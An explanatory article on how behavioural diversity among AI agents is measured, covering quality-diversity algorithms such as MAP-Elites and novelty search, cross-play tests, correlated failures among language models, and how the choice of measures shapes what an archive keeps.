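# Measuring behavioural diversity among AI agents: how measures are chosen and what they capture

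## What does it mean to call a population of AI agents diverse?

An AI agent is a program that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a controller that moves a robot's legs, a player in a video game, or a language model that trades shares. Behavioural diversity is the extent to which a set of agents act differently from one another. Researchers often want a diverse set, and often publish a number to show that they have one. The meaning of that number depends on which differences someone chose to measure, usually before any of the agents had started learning.

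Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the kind of machine learning in which an agent improves by trial and error. *Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization through Diverse Quality Species* (Wickman, Poudel and colleagues, 2023) describes the standard setup. At each step, the agent receives the state of its environment and responds with an action. The environment then returns a new state and a reward, a number that scores the step. The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, usually with less weight on later ones. The agent's policy is the rule by which it picks its actions, now nearly always a neural network, and a trajectory is the record of what it saw and did during one run. With language models, the network is only part of the policy, because the prompt and the settings for random sampling also shape what the agent does. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity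 Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) therefore compares whole configurations, each consisting of a model with its prompt and settings.

A population is a set of agents that someone compares with one another, whether or not they interact, such as ten chess programs on ten computers. A team is a set of agents that act together in one environment, such as four robots carrying a table.

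Researchers test whether separately trained cooperative agents can work together by comparing their scores in self-play and cross-play. In self-play, an agent plays with copies of itself or the partner it trained with, while in cross-play it plays with an agent from a different training run. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues, 2026) puts the scores in a square table with one row and one column per run, so that self-play scores lie on the diagonal and cross-play scores everywhere else. If the diagonal average is much higher than the average of the rest, the agents rely on arbitrary conventions from their own training. *Expected Return Symmetries* (2025) notes that training in self-play often has this result. *Off-Belief Learning* (2021) gives an example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. In three-player games, agents trained with a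 method called Other-Play averaged 23.98 in self-play but 17.36 in cross-play. Each run had learned a good way to play that did not work well with the others, which the self-play scores alone would not have shown.

### Different networks, same behaviour

Comparing agents' networks directly does not show how differently the agents behave, because different parameters can produce the same behaviour. For example, swapping two of a network's internal units, along with all their connections, changes its list of parameters but not the function it computes, so the agent behaves exactly as before. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, make a broader version of this point about a walking robot. If one describes the robot only by where it ends up, the many ways to encode a policy that gets it there "collapse to the same behavior". *Quality Diversity* (2016) calls this genetic aliasing.

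Differences in training don't reliably indicate differences in behaviour either. Changing only the random seed can change how agents coordinate, and *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025) relies on this to produce unfamiliar test partners. Wolski and colleagues varied much more than the seed, training agents for the cooperative game Yokai with 22 versions of the same method that differed in network type, learning-rate schedule and other details. They dropped the 11 versions whose agents played badly. Among the rest, agents from different versions scored an average of 4.85 together, against 4.89 for agents from different runs of one version, so the changes in code added no measurable incompatibility. The changes may still have affected how the agents play, since cross-play only detects differences that affect the score.

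People also want diverse agents for different purposes. Some want training partners. Fictitious Co-Play trains a cooperative agent alongside a population of self-play agents from different stages of learning, so that it meets beginners as well as experts. Roboticists want repertoires of skills, such as the six-legged robot in Chatzilygeroudis, Cully and colleagues (2020), in *Quality-Diversity Optimization*, which has a separate gait for each place it might need to reach. Lehman and Stanley use diversity for exploration. They reward a two-legged robot for falling over in new ways, and once it has exhausted those, it has to walk to do something new. Nikolaidis (2024), in *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization*, wants simulated users, some less rational than others, to discover before deployment what a kitchen robot does when a distracted person forgets to empty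 a pot of boiling water. People who set several agents to check or outvote one another want agents that don't fail together.

With shared failures, counting agents is especially misleading. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, show why with a short formula. Suppose $N$ agents each make errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two have an average correlation $\rho$. The variance of the group's average error is then

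$$\frac{(1-\rho)\,\sigma^2}{N} + \rho\,\sigma^2 .$$

Adding agents shrinks the left-hand term towards zero but does not change the right-hand term, which is irreducible. Ross and colleagues gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios and examined the part of each model's trading that the gap between price and true value did not explain. The irreducible term was 0.010, about half the variance of a single model (0.021). More capable pairs of models were more strongly correlated, while sharing a provider made no significant difference.

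Giving agents different instructions doesn't guarantee diversity either. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026), 25 agents with different personas, all running on the same small model, discussed contested topics for ten rounds. In 53 runs, every agent that held a stance ended on the same side. *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) tried mixing models and sampling more randomly, but neither solved the problem.

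### The quality-diversity problem

The most explicit account of what it means for a population to be diverse comes from quality-diversity algorithms, which search for many good and different solutions instead of a single best one. *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021) states the problem in terms of $\theta$, the list of parameters that fixes an agent's policy. An objective $f(\theta)$ gives one number for how well the agent performs, and measures $m_1(\theta), \dots, m_k(\theta)$ give $k$ more numbers that typically describe how it behaves.

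*Approximating Gradients for Differentiable Quality Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a good example with the half-cheetah, a simulated runner with one front and one back leg. The objective is to run well, and the measures are the share of time each foot touches the ground. One policy walks on the back foot and taps with the front, while another walks on the front foot and jerks the back one. Both move forward, but they score differently on the two measures.

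The measure space $S$ is the set of all values that the measures can jointly take. The task is to find, for every point $s$ in $S$, the best agent that behaves that way:

$$\max_{\theta} f(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad m(\theta) = s, \qquad \text{for all } s \in S .$$

Since $S$ is continuous, a complete answer would need infinitely many agents. Algorithms therefore divide the space into $M$ cells, keep at most one agent in each, and search for agents that make the sum $\sum_{i=1}^{M} f(\theta_i)$ as large as possible. The agents they keep form the archive.

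A slow agent in one cell never competes with a fast agent in another. *Quality Diversity* states the underlying assumption that every part of the behaviour space matters equally. This is quite a strong assumption when one part contains, for example, a runner that hardly moves.

Early researchers, including Lehman and Stanley, called the output of a measure function a "behaviour characterisation", "behaviour descriptor" or "feature descriptor". Fontaine and Nikolaidis used the term "measure functions" in 2021, and Tjanaka, Zhang and colleagues adopted "measures" for their software library in *pyribs* (2023). *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (2026) still uses the word.

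### How MAP-Elites fills an archive

The best-known algorithm of the family is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, introduced. The web page *Quality Diversity Algorithms* lists among its recent uses Meta's search for adversarial prompts for Llama 3 and Google's AlphaEvolve, a system that looks for new mathematical results. The user picks an objective, the measures, their range and the size of the cells. After that the procedure is short:

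1. Evaluate an agent by running it, and record its quality and its measure values. The first batch of agents is random.
2. Locate the cell into which its measure values fall.
3. Keep the better agent. If the cell is empty, the newcomer takes it. If not, the newcomer replaces the occupant only by scoring higher, and the algorithm discards the loser.
4. Mutate: choose an occupied cell at random, copy its agent and make small random changes to the copy's parameters.
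5. Repeat from step 1 with the copy, until time or computing power runs out.

Nobody can choose parameters to target a particular cell, because an agent's cell is unknown until the agent has run. A mutated copy may end up in its parent's cell or some distance away, and a mediocre agent in one cell can be the ancestor of an excellent one in another.

Mouret and Clune give two possible reasons why some cells stay empty, which are that no agent could behave that way or that the search failed to find one that does. Failed search can leave many cells empty. Fontaine and Nikolaidis ran several algorithms for 10,000 iterations on a simulated arm with 1,000 joints, using the position of the arm's tip as the measures. MAP-Elites filled 8% of the cells. A method that also used gradients, which indicate how a change in parameters alters the objective and the measures, filled 74% of the same grid. Most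 of the cells that MAP-Elites left empty were therefore positions the arm could reach but the search had missed.

### Six agents on a three-by-three grid

An invented example shows how agents are recorded. The agents control a two-footed runner like the half-cheetah. The share of time each foot touches the ground is classed as low (under 33%), middle, or high (over 67%), which makes nine cells. Quality is the distance run, in metres. Agents A to E are generated at random and evaluated in that order, and F is a mutated copy of B.

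| Agent | Front foot | Back foot | Distance | Cell (front, back) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 80% | 6 | low, high | takes an empty cell |
| B | 75% | 20% | 4 | high, low | takes an empty cell |
| C | 50% | 50% | 7 | middle, middle | takes an empty cell |
| D | 20% | 90% | 8 | low, high | replaces A |
| E | 45% | 60% | 5 | middle, middle | loses to C |
| F | 70% | 45% | 3 | high, middle | takes an empty cell |

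The archive now holds B, C, D and F. Coverage is the share of cells that contain an agent, which here is 4/9, or 44%. Mouret and Clune divide instead by the number of cells that can be filled, so if two of the nine were physically impossible, coverage would be 4/7, or 57%. The QD-score, which *Quality Diversity* uses as its main measure, is the sum of the best quality in each cell, with zero for empty cells, which here is 4 + 7 + 8 + 3 = 22. The sum makes sense only if quality cannot be negative, because otherwise a new agent in an empty cell could lower the score.

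A population can have high coverage and a low QD-score. Nine agents that each ran two metres, one per cell, would have a coverage of 100% but a QD-score of only 18. In one of the maze runs in *Quality Diversity*, all 1,024 cells were full, but the score was about 421,000 out of a possible 1,024,000.

Suppose that C moves in long bounds and that E, alone among the six, takes quick short steps. Step length is not one of the measures, so E counts as a worse version of C and is discarded, even though a person watching the six would probably call its gait the most obvious difference among them. If E had run nine metres instead of five, it would have replaced C, and the bounding gait would have been lost instead. Coverage is 44% either way. Mouret and Clune carefully describe the members of an archive as diverse "at least according to the dimensions of the feature space".

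Suppose instead that the user had added step length as a third measure, divided into short and long. The grid would have 18 cells, and E would have its own cell, so the archive would keep one more gait. With the same six agents, coverage would fall to 5/18, or 28%, while the QD-score would rise to 27. Comparing either figure across archives is therefore not very informative when their measures or cells differ, even if the task is identical.

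### Three choices behind every claim

Any claim that a population of agents is diverse depends on three choices: what to observe about each agent, how to compare two agents, and how to summarise the comparisons. MAP-Elites is one way to make these choices. Novelty search, the method of Lehman and Stanley, is another, and scores each agent by its average distance from the most similar agents so far. Tieman and Markou measure how much better two models' text answers compress together than separately, correcting for length and for the mix of characters. They then summarise a group of five models with the Vendi score, an effective number of distinct members between one and five.

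| Method | What it observes | How it compares two agents | How it sums up |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune) | the user's measures, such as foot contact | same cell or different cells | number of occupied cells |
| Novelty search (Lehman and Stanley) | for instance, where a robot ends up | distance between those points | average over the nearest neighbours |
| Cross-play (Wolski and colleagues) | joint scores | score together against scores in self-play | average gap |
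| Compression (Tieman and Markou) | answers to 100 open-ended prompts | shared structure in the text | Vendi score |

These choices are separate, and changing any of them can reverse the conclusion. If we keep the observations from the worked example but replace cells with straight-line distance, A and D, which counted as the same because they shared a cell, are about 14 percentage points apart. Two runners whose front feet touch the ground 66% and 68% of the time, and who are otherwise alike, counted as different kinds of agent on the grid but are nearly identical by distance. How the differences are summarised also matters. If a population consists of two tight clusters far apart, the average distance can be high, while a count of distinct behaviours would be about two.

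If a measure leaves out the relevant behaviour, the other choices cannot make up for it. A finer grid would have kept A distinct, but no grid on foot contact, however fine, can show that E takes short steps. Nor can any distance or average computed from the same two numbers.

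## How does the choice of measures change what a population contains?

The chosen measures $m$ divide all possible agents into classes. Two agents with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$ belong to the same class if $m(\theta) = m(\theta')$ or, on a grid, if both values fall in the same cell. A search for diversity rewards agents for being in new classes. It doesn't reward any other variation, so a population can be very diverse on the chosen measures but almost uniform in other ways.

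Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2013), in *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search*, call it conflation when agents that look clearly different get nearly the same measure values. They used novelty search, which rewards only new behaviour, to evolve controllers for a swarm of seven simulated robots that had to gather in one place in a three-metre-square arena. They tried two descriptions of behaviour, each sampled every five seconds. The first was the robots' average distance from the centre of the swarm, which does not show whether the robots stand in groups or alone. The second was the number of separate clusters, which does not show how far apart the clusters are.

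The best scores under the two measures did not differ significantly, but the swarms solved the task in different ways. With the distance measure, the robots in many swarms drove to a wall, followed it, and then formed a cluster beside it or met near the middle. With the cluster measure, robots that met began to follow one another in circles, until the whole swarm moved in single file. Evolution driven by reward mostly found a third pattern, in which robots circled and stopped when they met. It avoided the walls because heading for them at first moves the robots further apart, which lowers the reward.

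Coverage may not reveal differences in what populations contain. *Motif Diversity in Human Liver ChIP-seq Data Using MAP-Elites* (2026) reports an example from outside robotics, a search for short DNA patterns. Different measures gave similar coverage, but the archives contained different variants, and one pair of measures led to better patterns on average.

Raisbeck, Allen and Lee (2021), in *Agent Spaces*, object that when users choose the measure, the diversity a search achieves depends on what they believe about the problem. They consider instead describing an agent by its actions in a fixed set of states, which requires no knowledge of the task. But someone still has to pick the states and decide how much each one counts, and the measure can count two agents as different because of a state that neither ever reaches. Lehman and Stanley had accepted from the start that the choice is subjective,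 and advised fitting the measure to each domain.

### Too easy to satisfy, or too little to learn

A measure can fail because agents can take any value on it without doing anything of interest. Random noise is the extreme case. Suppose that a measure assigns each evaluated agent to one of $M$ cells at random. After $n$ evaluations, the expected coverage is

$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{M}\right)^{n} .$$

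*Behavioral Foundation Models for Quality Diversity* (Bendib, Perrin-Gilbert and Sigaud, 2026) uses a grid of 50 by 50 cells for simulated robots. On that grid, 10,000 evaluations would fill about 98% of the 2,500 cells, even if all 10,000 agents were copies of one policy.

*Discovering Quality-Diversity Algorithms via Meta-Black-Box Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment that replaced the measures in a quality-diversity algorithm with random numbers. The algorithm had learned rules for which agents compete. On robot control tasks, the version with random measures did about as well as an ordinary genetic algorithm, which uses no measures. With measures chosen for the task, the algorithm did significantly better than both. The algorithm was otherwise the same, so the benefit came from the information in the measures.

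Noise can also come from the agents' own behaviour. *Iteratively Learn Diverse Strategies with State Distance Information* (Fu, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated football team with one idle player at the back. If the diversity score compares the actions that teams choose, the idle player can raise it by acting at random, even though the attack stays the same. The paper also gives an example on a five-by-five grid, where an agent walks from one corner to the opposite one. Two routes run close to the diagonal and another follows the edge. One common way of comparing actions puts the two diagonal routes further apart (1/2) than a diagonal route and the edge route (1/8). A distance based on the squares visited gives 5.7 and 11.3 for the same pairs, which agrees with how the routes look to a person.

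A measure can also have the opposite fault and provide almost no information about an agent, or nothing new. *Quality Diversity under Sparse Interaction and Sparse Reward* (Huber, Helenon and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem with robots learning to grasp objects. It describes each attempt by the position of the gripper when it first touched the object. This is a sensible way to tell grasps apart, but many random movements never touch the object, so they have no value on the measure. A large share of failures therefore look the same early in the search, when telling them apart would be most useful. The paper compares 15 methods on ten combinations of robot and object. Versions of MAP-Elites that chose successful grasps first as parents performed best by a large margin, and methods that relied on novelty explored poorly.

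A measure can also vary widely among agents but add no information beyond the reward. Suppose the only measure for the two-footed runner is the distance it runs, which is also its quality. The archive will then contain one agent for each interval of distance, from a runner that falls over at once to the best one found. Agents in the same interval have nearly the same quality, so they have little to compete on. This range of skill could be useful for training a partner that has to cope with beginners, but all the runners might have the same gait.

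When a measure has little to do with the reward, poor agents can fill its whole range. Tying it more closely to the reward prevents this, but the closer the tie, the less information the measure adds beyond the reward. *Quality Diversity* defines a measure's alignment with quality as the degree to which finding new values of the measure also tends to lead to better performance. Most published applications in 2016 used unaligned measures, because the differences people find interesting, such as the number of legs on a walking robot, are usually not the ones that make an agent better.

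### The maze experiments

*Confronting The Challenge Of Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and colleagues, 2015) studied alignment in a fairly simple maze, where unaligned measures often slowed the search. *Quality Diversity* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley) then tested whether searches with unaligned measures would stop working altogether in harder mazes.

The simulated robot drives at a constant speed, steered by an evolved network that senses nearby walls and the direction and distance of the goal. During the search, a robot's quality is how close it finishes to the goal in a straight line. This measure is deceptive because some dead ends are near the goal but behind a wall. If a robot improves its score by driving into one, its score has to fall before it can improve further. The small maze has one such trap, around the start. The two larger mazes, called gauntlets, each have four routes with several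 traps in a row, and a time limit too strict for a robot to enter a trap and still reach the goal. Some routes are easier than others in the asymmetric gauntlet, while all four are about equally hard in the symmetric one, which is the hardest maze.

The experimenters compared two behaviour characterisations (BCs), or descriptions of behaviour. EndpointBC is the robot's final $x$ and $y$ position. DirectionBC divides the run into five equal parts and records whether the robot mostly faced north, east, south or west in each, which gives $4^5 = 1{,}024$ cells. EndpointBC is highly aligned with quality, since a robot that keeps finding new places to stop will eventually stop at the goal. It also captures differences that the reward misses, because two robots can stop equally far from the goal in different corridors. DirectionBC is almost unrelated to quality, because a robot can produce all 1,024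 sequences of headings without ever reaching the goal.

There were 15 treatments. One was ordinary evolution on the reward. Ten paired each of five algorithms, novelty search and four quality-diversity methods, with each of the two measures. The last four used both measures together. Each treatment had 20 runs in each maze, for a total of 900 runs. Each run had 250,000 evaluations in the small maze and a million in the gauntlets. The experimenters computed every QD-score on the DirectionBC grid, regardless of what had guided the search, because they assumed the user wanted variety of headings. For this final score they measured quality by the shortest drivable path to the goal, which none of the algorithms could use.

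In both gauntlets, every search driven only by DirectionBC made less progress towards the goal than ordinary evolution on the reward. In the symmetric gauntlet, only one of the five DirectionBC algorithms reached the goal, and it found two solutions in its 20 runs. All the treatments that included EndpointBC did better than evolution on the reward. The evidence that EndpointBC treatments did better ($p < 0.001$) is stronger than the evidence that DirectionBC alone did worse ($p < 0.05$), but the tests did not correct for the large number of comparisons.

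It is less surprising that DirectionBC searches struggled to reach the goal than that, in the hardest maze, they also lost on their own measure:

| Maze | DirectionBC only | EndpointBC only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | best methods near the maximum | low | best methods near the maximum |
| Asymmetric gauntlet | middling | about the same | highest |
| Symmetric gauntlet | low | significantly higher | level with the best EndpointBC search |

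The entries compare QD-scores on the DirectionBC grid. The EndpointBC search scored higher there than the DirectionBC search, even though only the DirectionBC search looked for varied headings. This can happen because the QD-score adds up the quality of every filled cell, so a search that fills fewer cells can still score higher if their quality is high enough. For example, with invented numbers, 300 cells with an average quality of 900 score 270,000, while all 1,024 cells with an average of 250 score 256,000. In the symmetric gauntlet, the DirectionBC searches typically gained points quickly and then stopped at a low score, whereas the EndpointBC searches rose slowly and went much higher.

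The same weakness appears in the small maze, but in a milder form. Most runs of MAP-Elites with DirectionBC scored between 950,000 and a million, close to the maximum. Like the run that scored 421,000, two others scored low (791,000 and 680,000) despite filling every cell. In all three, many cells held robots that drove around inside the trap near the start, facing different ways.

Using only EndpointBC is unsatisfactory because the headings then vary only by luck. *Quality Diversity* proposes searching with both measures, as does *Searching For Quality Diversity When Diversity Is Unaligned With Quality* (Pugh, Soros and Stanley, 2016). In the version based on MAP-Elites, each measure has its own grid. The algorithm takes equal numbers of parents from each grid and considers every new agent for both, so an agent can enter one, both or neither. A robot that escapes a trap therefore survives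 in the EndpointBC grid even if its headings are not new, and its descendants can later fill DirectionBC cells with better robots.

The most reliable method was a version of novelty search that rewarded a robot for a new final position, for new headings, and for beating robots with similar headings. It was among the best in all three mazes. On the symmetric gauntlet it tied with the best EndpointBC search ($p = 0.163$) and reached a high score sooner, but the best searches with EndpointBC alone were better at reaching the goal in that maze.

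Combining all the measures in a single grid, instead of giving each its own, multiplies the number of cells. If each measure's grid has about 1,000 cells, two separate grids have about 2,000 cells in total, while a combined grid has about a million.

### Extra measures that distract a swarm

Adding the right measure helped in the mazes. Gomes and colleagues give an example of the reverse, from the same 2013 study as the gathering robots. Five robots share a charging station that holds only one at a time. Each starts with 1,000 units of energy and uses 5 units a second standing still or 10 at full speed. Even a robot that never moves runs out of energy after 200 seconds of a 250-second run, so to survive, each robot has to find the station and later make room for the others.

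The simple description of behaviour measured the number of robots alive at the end and the average energy of the living ones, both of which are almost the same as the reward. The extended description added the robots' average speed and their average distance from the station. Over 30 runs per setup, novelty search with the simple description regularly came close to the maximum score, with four or five survivors. It did significantly better than evolution that selected for the reward, which failed to produce a viable swarm in a third of its runs. Novelty search scored significantly lower with the extended description, although it was still improving when the runs ended.

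The added measures made it easier for the search to find new behaviours without keeping the robots alive. A swarm whose members all die can still move at many speeds and stay at many distances from the station, and each combination counts as new. In almost all the regions the search explored, at most one robot survived. The region where the whole swarm often survived was among the least visited.

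Adding measures had done no such harm in the gathering task, where scores rose slightly after Gomes and colleagues joined the two descriptions into one twice as long. Distance from the centre and number of clusters are much more closely tied than speed and survival, since a swarm in many clusters cannot also be close together. The longer description therefore added few new ways to behave.

The speed measure was still useful. The simple measures produced better swarms, but the extended ones, which included speed, led more often to one interesting strategy among the successes. In this strategy, a robot charged, moved a short way off and stood nearly still until it needed energy again, since standing still uses little energy. Novelty search found greater variety with the simple description, but this came from variations on the same few patterns, such as different energy thresholds for entering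 and leaving the station.

### Checking measures before a long search

Some bad choices of measures are easy to detect by running a few thousand varied agents and checking first which values occur at all. *Generating Diverse Challenging Terrains for Legged Robots Using Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2025) describes a search for difficult ground on which to test a walking robot. Five measures give each type of penalty's share of the total, in ten intervals, and a sixth records whether the robot's pelvis hit the ground. The grid has $10^5 \times 2 = 200{,}000$ cells, but the five shares must add up to 1. If we ignore values exactly on a border between intervals, only 1,750 of the 100,000 combinations of intervals allow this, so about 3,500 cells can be filled. Even a perfect search would cover less than 2% of the grid. The study sensibly reports the number of terrains instead of coverage.

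The shares are also an example of redundancy, because any four of them determine the fifth. A simpler example is describing the runner by the share of time its front foot is on the ground and the share of time the same foot is in the air. Dividing each share into three intervals gives nine cells, but only the three on one diagonal can contain an agent. Redundant measures do little harm to novelty search, as seen with the gathering robots. On a grid, however, they make coverage look worse than it is and make the population seem to vary in two ways when it varies in one.

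The relation to quality needs more care, because an ordinary correlation can be misleading. If the goal is in the middle of a maze, a robot's final $x$ position may have no correlation with its distance from the goal, even though $x$ and $y$ together determine that distance exactly. *Quality Diversity* gives two better signs of alignment. Agents with the same measure values should have a narrow range of quality, and the best quality possible should be similar in neighbouring regions. The first can be put as a number:

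$$\eta^2 = 1 - \frac{\text{average variance of quality within a cell}}{\text{variance of quality over all agents}} ,$$

where the average gives each cell a weight equal to its number of agents. A value near 1 means that the measures almost fix the quality, so one should check whether they add anything to it. A value near 0 means that good and bad agents are mixed in every cell, as one would expect with DirectionBC. Cells need several agents each for this to work, since a cell with a single agent has no variance and pushes the value up.

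Pugh, Soros and Stanley also suggest an experimental test, which starts with an ordinary search on the reward. If that search regularly succeeds, the task is probably easy enough for an unaligned measure on its own. If it fails, the next step is to run novelty search with the measure that is supposed to be aligned. If novelty search does no better than the search on the reward, that measure is unlikely to help the unaligned one get past the traps. The test takes up to two extra searches, but it does not require guessing what the task is like.

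### Range, resolution and the number of measures

Even with good measures, the user has to choose where each axis starts and ends and how finely to divide it. Suppose the axis for a runner's speed goes from 0 to 50 metres per second in ten intervals, but no runner exceeds 5. All the runners then fall into the first interval, so the measure no longer distinguishes between them. If the axis ends at 2 metres per second instead, the software either puts all the faster runners in the last interval or discards them, depending on how it handles values outside the range.

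The width of the cells in MAP-Elites determines which agents compete. With a single cell, it keeps only the best agent, like any other optimiser. With extremely narrow cells, nearly every agent gets its own, so bad ones survive and tiny differences count as diversity. MAP-Elites also picks parents evenly from the occupied cells, so if the user divides one part of an axis more finely than the rest, agents from that part will have more offspring.

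Dividing each of $k$ measures into $b$ intervals gives $b^k$ cells, so the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of measures. Bendib and colleagues evaluate 200,000 policies per run on their 50-by-50 grid, an average of 80 per cell. A third measure at the same resolution would give 125,000 cells and an average of 1.6 evaluations per cell. A fourth would give 6.25 million cells, and the same run could fill at most 3.2% of them.

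One can avoid this by fixing the number of cells and spreading them over the space, but *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2025) notes that the cells then grow as measures are added. If every axis runs from 0 to 1 and there are 2,500 cells, the typical cell is 0.02 wide with two measures and about 0.27 wide with six. With six measures, an agent whose foot is on the ground 10% of the time may well share a cell with one whose foot is on the ground 30% of the time.

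More axes can still be useful. *AutoQD* (2025), which learns its measures from data, achieved higher QD-scores and Vendi scores as the number of measures rose from one to four, though a smaller share of the agents it found were good. Keeping a separate grid for each measure, as in the mazes, makes the number of cells grow in proportion to the number of measures. But separate grids do not require the archive to cover combinations of measures. An archive might have robots that end in every corridor and robots with every sequence of headings, but the robots that end in any one corridor might have only a few of those sequences.

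### Tests from 2025 and 2026

The maze and swarm results date from 2016 and 2013 and come from small evolved networks in simple simulators. More recent experiments use harder tasks. In *Loreley*, Chen (2026) had coding agents speed up Zstandard, a widely used compression program. An archive sorted versions of the whole program by a numerical summary of their code, and the agents could build on any version it kept. After 48 attempts, the chosen version compressed data 0.82% faster than the original, averaged over seven runs. Always editing the best version so far gave 0.96%, and starting from the original each time gave 0.50%. Neither difference from the archive's result was statistically clear. Chen points out that a measure may separate programs without separating useful starting points for the next edit. The experiment compared whole search methods and did not vary the measure, so it can't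 show whether this explains the archive's result.

Garrabé, Khoramshahi and Doncieux (2026), in *Autonomously Acquiring Robot Manipulation Skills with Language-Driven Quality-Diversity*, did vary the measures, on four tasks for a simulated robot arm. An expert wrote one measure per task to capture differences that matter to a user, such as where the gripper first touches a mug. In the alternative method, a language model (GPT-4o, already an old one by then) proposed moments in a run and quantities to record at them. For grasping it proposed four of each, which makes 16 measures. The algorithm kept a grid for each one and offered every new movement to all of them. A third method used a single measure from the language model. All had the same number of evaluations. The experimenters then counted how many cells of the expert's grid each method had filled with successful movements, on average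 over five runs:

| Task | Expert's measure | One measure from the model | Many measures from the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a mug | 6 | 141 | 376 |
| Open a drawer | 113 | 97 | 334 |
| Turn on a tap | 85 | 85 | 85 |
| Slide a mug | 110 | 138 | 141 |

On three of the four tasks, searching with many other measures filled more of the expert's grid than searching with the expert's measure. This repeats the reversal seen ten years earlier in the symmetric gauntlet, now in tasks that simulate physical contact. Garrabé and colleagues explain it by distinguishing measures that describe from measures that drive, as Huber and colleagues had also done. The expert's measures describe the differences people care about, but few early attempts get a useful value on them. Most of the model's measures vary even among failed attempts, so they drive the search towards its first successes.

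The runs in this comparison lasted only 50 generations, and Garrabé and colleagues expect the expert's measure to overtake in longer ones. Results also varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 181 cells for grasping. The method with many measures also chose the best of three reward functions. The experiment didn't test several measures written by an expert, so it supports searching with many measures more than it supports having a language model write them.

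Counting successful movements would have given quite a different picture of the mug-sliding task from the expert's grid, which records where the mug ends up. The search found about 85,500 distinct ways to slide the mug with many measures, against 4,000 with one measure from the model, but this 21-fold increase filled only three more cells on the grid.

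## Can descriptors be learned instead of chosen by hand?

The language model that Garrabé and colleagues used still proposed named quantities, which a person could read and reject. Other methods don't use named quantities. Some compare everything that two robots sensed and did, some compress such records into a few numbers, and some train a network on judgements about which behaviours look alike. A search can use the resulting numbers as descriptors, as it would use foot contact.

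### Comparing whole records

The simplest alternative to choosing a measure is to record all of a robot's sensor readings and motor commands and compare the records. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (Gomes, Mariano and Christensen, 2014) describes several generic distances for this comparison. The Hamming distance counts the positions at which two sequences of on-off values differ. The state count tallies how often each combination of readings and commands occurs in each record, then compares the tallies.

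Either can disagree with what a person would see. Suppose that a sensor on a runner's foot records 1 for contact and 0 for no contact, over ten time steps:

| Runner | Record | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| X | 0101010101 | taps the foot |
| Y | 1010101010 | taps the foot, one step out of phase with X |
| Z | 0000011111 | holds the foot up, then stands on it |

The Hamming distance between X and Y is 10, the maximum, although they have the same gait. The distance between X and Z is only 4. The state count has the opposite fault, because each runner touches the ground five times and the distance between any two of them is therefore zero.

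*Encouraging Behavioral Diversity in Evolutionary Robotics* (Mouret and Doncieux, 2012) compared ways of keeping evolving robots diverse. Across three tasks and two ways of encoding the robots, the Hamming distance was at least as efficient as measures designed for the task. But the purpose of diversity in that study was to stop evolution from settling too early on a poor solution, so the result doesn't show whether the robots would look varied to a user.

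Doncieux and Mouret (2013), in *Behavioral Diversity with Multiple Behavioral Distances*, combined several distances instead of choosing one. They tested five on a ball-collecting robot and a six-legged walker. Using several in one run improved performance, and switching between them at random worked better than averaging them and took less computing.

Generic distances still have two drawbacks, according to Gomes and colleagues. The space of possible behaviours is very large, and most of it has little to do with the task. A robot with 20 on–off sensors and motors, for example, can be in more than a million states at each time step. The distances are also hard to interpret, so a user can't easily tell what kind of variety the search has found.

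Their own method is a compromise. They noticed that hand-made measures in earlier studies mostly describe where things are relative to one another, either at the end of a run or on average. They therefore ask the designer only for a formal description of the task, which gives the groups of things, the properties that can change, and a way to measure the distance between any two things. A program then computes each group's size, average state, spread, and distance from the other groups. It keeps the average and final value of each feature, plus the length of the run.

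For the robots that share a charging station, the description has six changing properties per robot and one for the station. If we follow the formulas, this gives 21 numbers, against four in the longer of the two hand-made descriptions. Extra measures had already distracted this swarm once, so Gomes and colleagues put all the features on a common scale and then multiply each feature $k$ by the weight

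$$w_k = 0.25 + I(F; k) ,$$

where $I(F;k)$ is the mutual information between the feature and the reward $F$, or how much knowing one reveals about the other. In effect, the weights raise the measures' alignment with quality. In three swarm tasks, the derived measures performed about as well as hand-made ones, both in the quality of the best swarms and in how much of the behaviour space they explored. This is a good result, because earlier studies had tuned the hand-made measures for two of the tasks. But the program could use a robot's energy level only because someone had listed it as a property.

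### Compressing records with an autoencoder

AURORA, an algorithm that Grillotti and Cully (2021), in *Unsupervised Behaviour Discovery with Quality-Diversity Optimisation*, describe and test, needs no list of properties. It uses an autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a long record $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder produces an approximate copy $\hat{x}$ from the code alone. Training reduces the error $\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$. As the code is short, it has room only for the features that help most in reproducing the records. AURORA uses these as its measures:

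1. Run a batch of agents and store a record of each run, such as a picture of where the robot ended up.
2. Pass each record through the encoder. The code is the agent's position in the measure space.
3. Add an agent to the archive if its code is further than a threshold $d_{\min}$ from every other code there, or if it performs better than a close neighbour.
4. Copy and mutate agents from the archive, and go back to step 1.
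5. After iterations 10, 30, 60, 100 and so on, train the autoencoder further on the records of all the agents in the archive.
6. Recompute every code, empty the archive and add the agents again one by one.

The last step is necessary because training changes the encoder, so the same record gets a different code. Suppose an agent's code was (0.2, 0.5) before training and would be (3.1, −1.0) afterwards. If the archive kept the old code, a new agent that behaved identically would get the code (3.1, −1.0) and count as novel, because the two codes are far apart. The distances between agents change too, so two that were far apart may now be close enough to compete.

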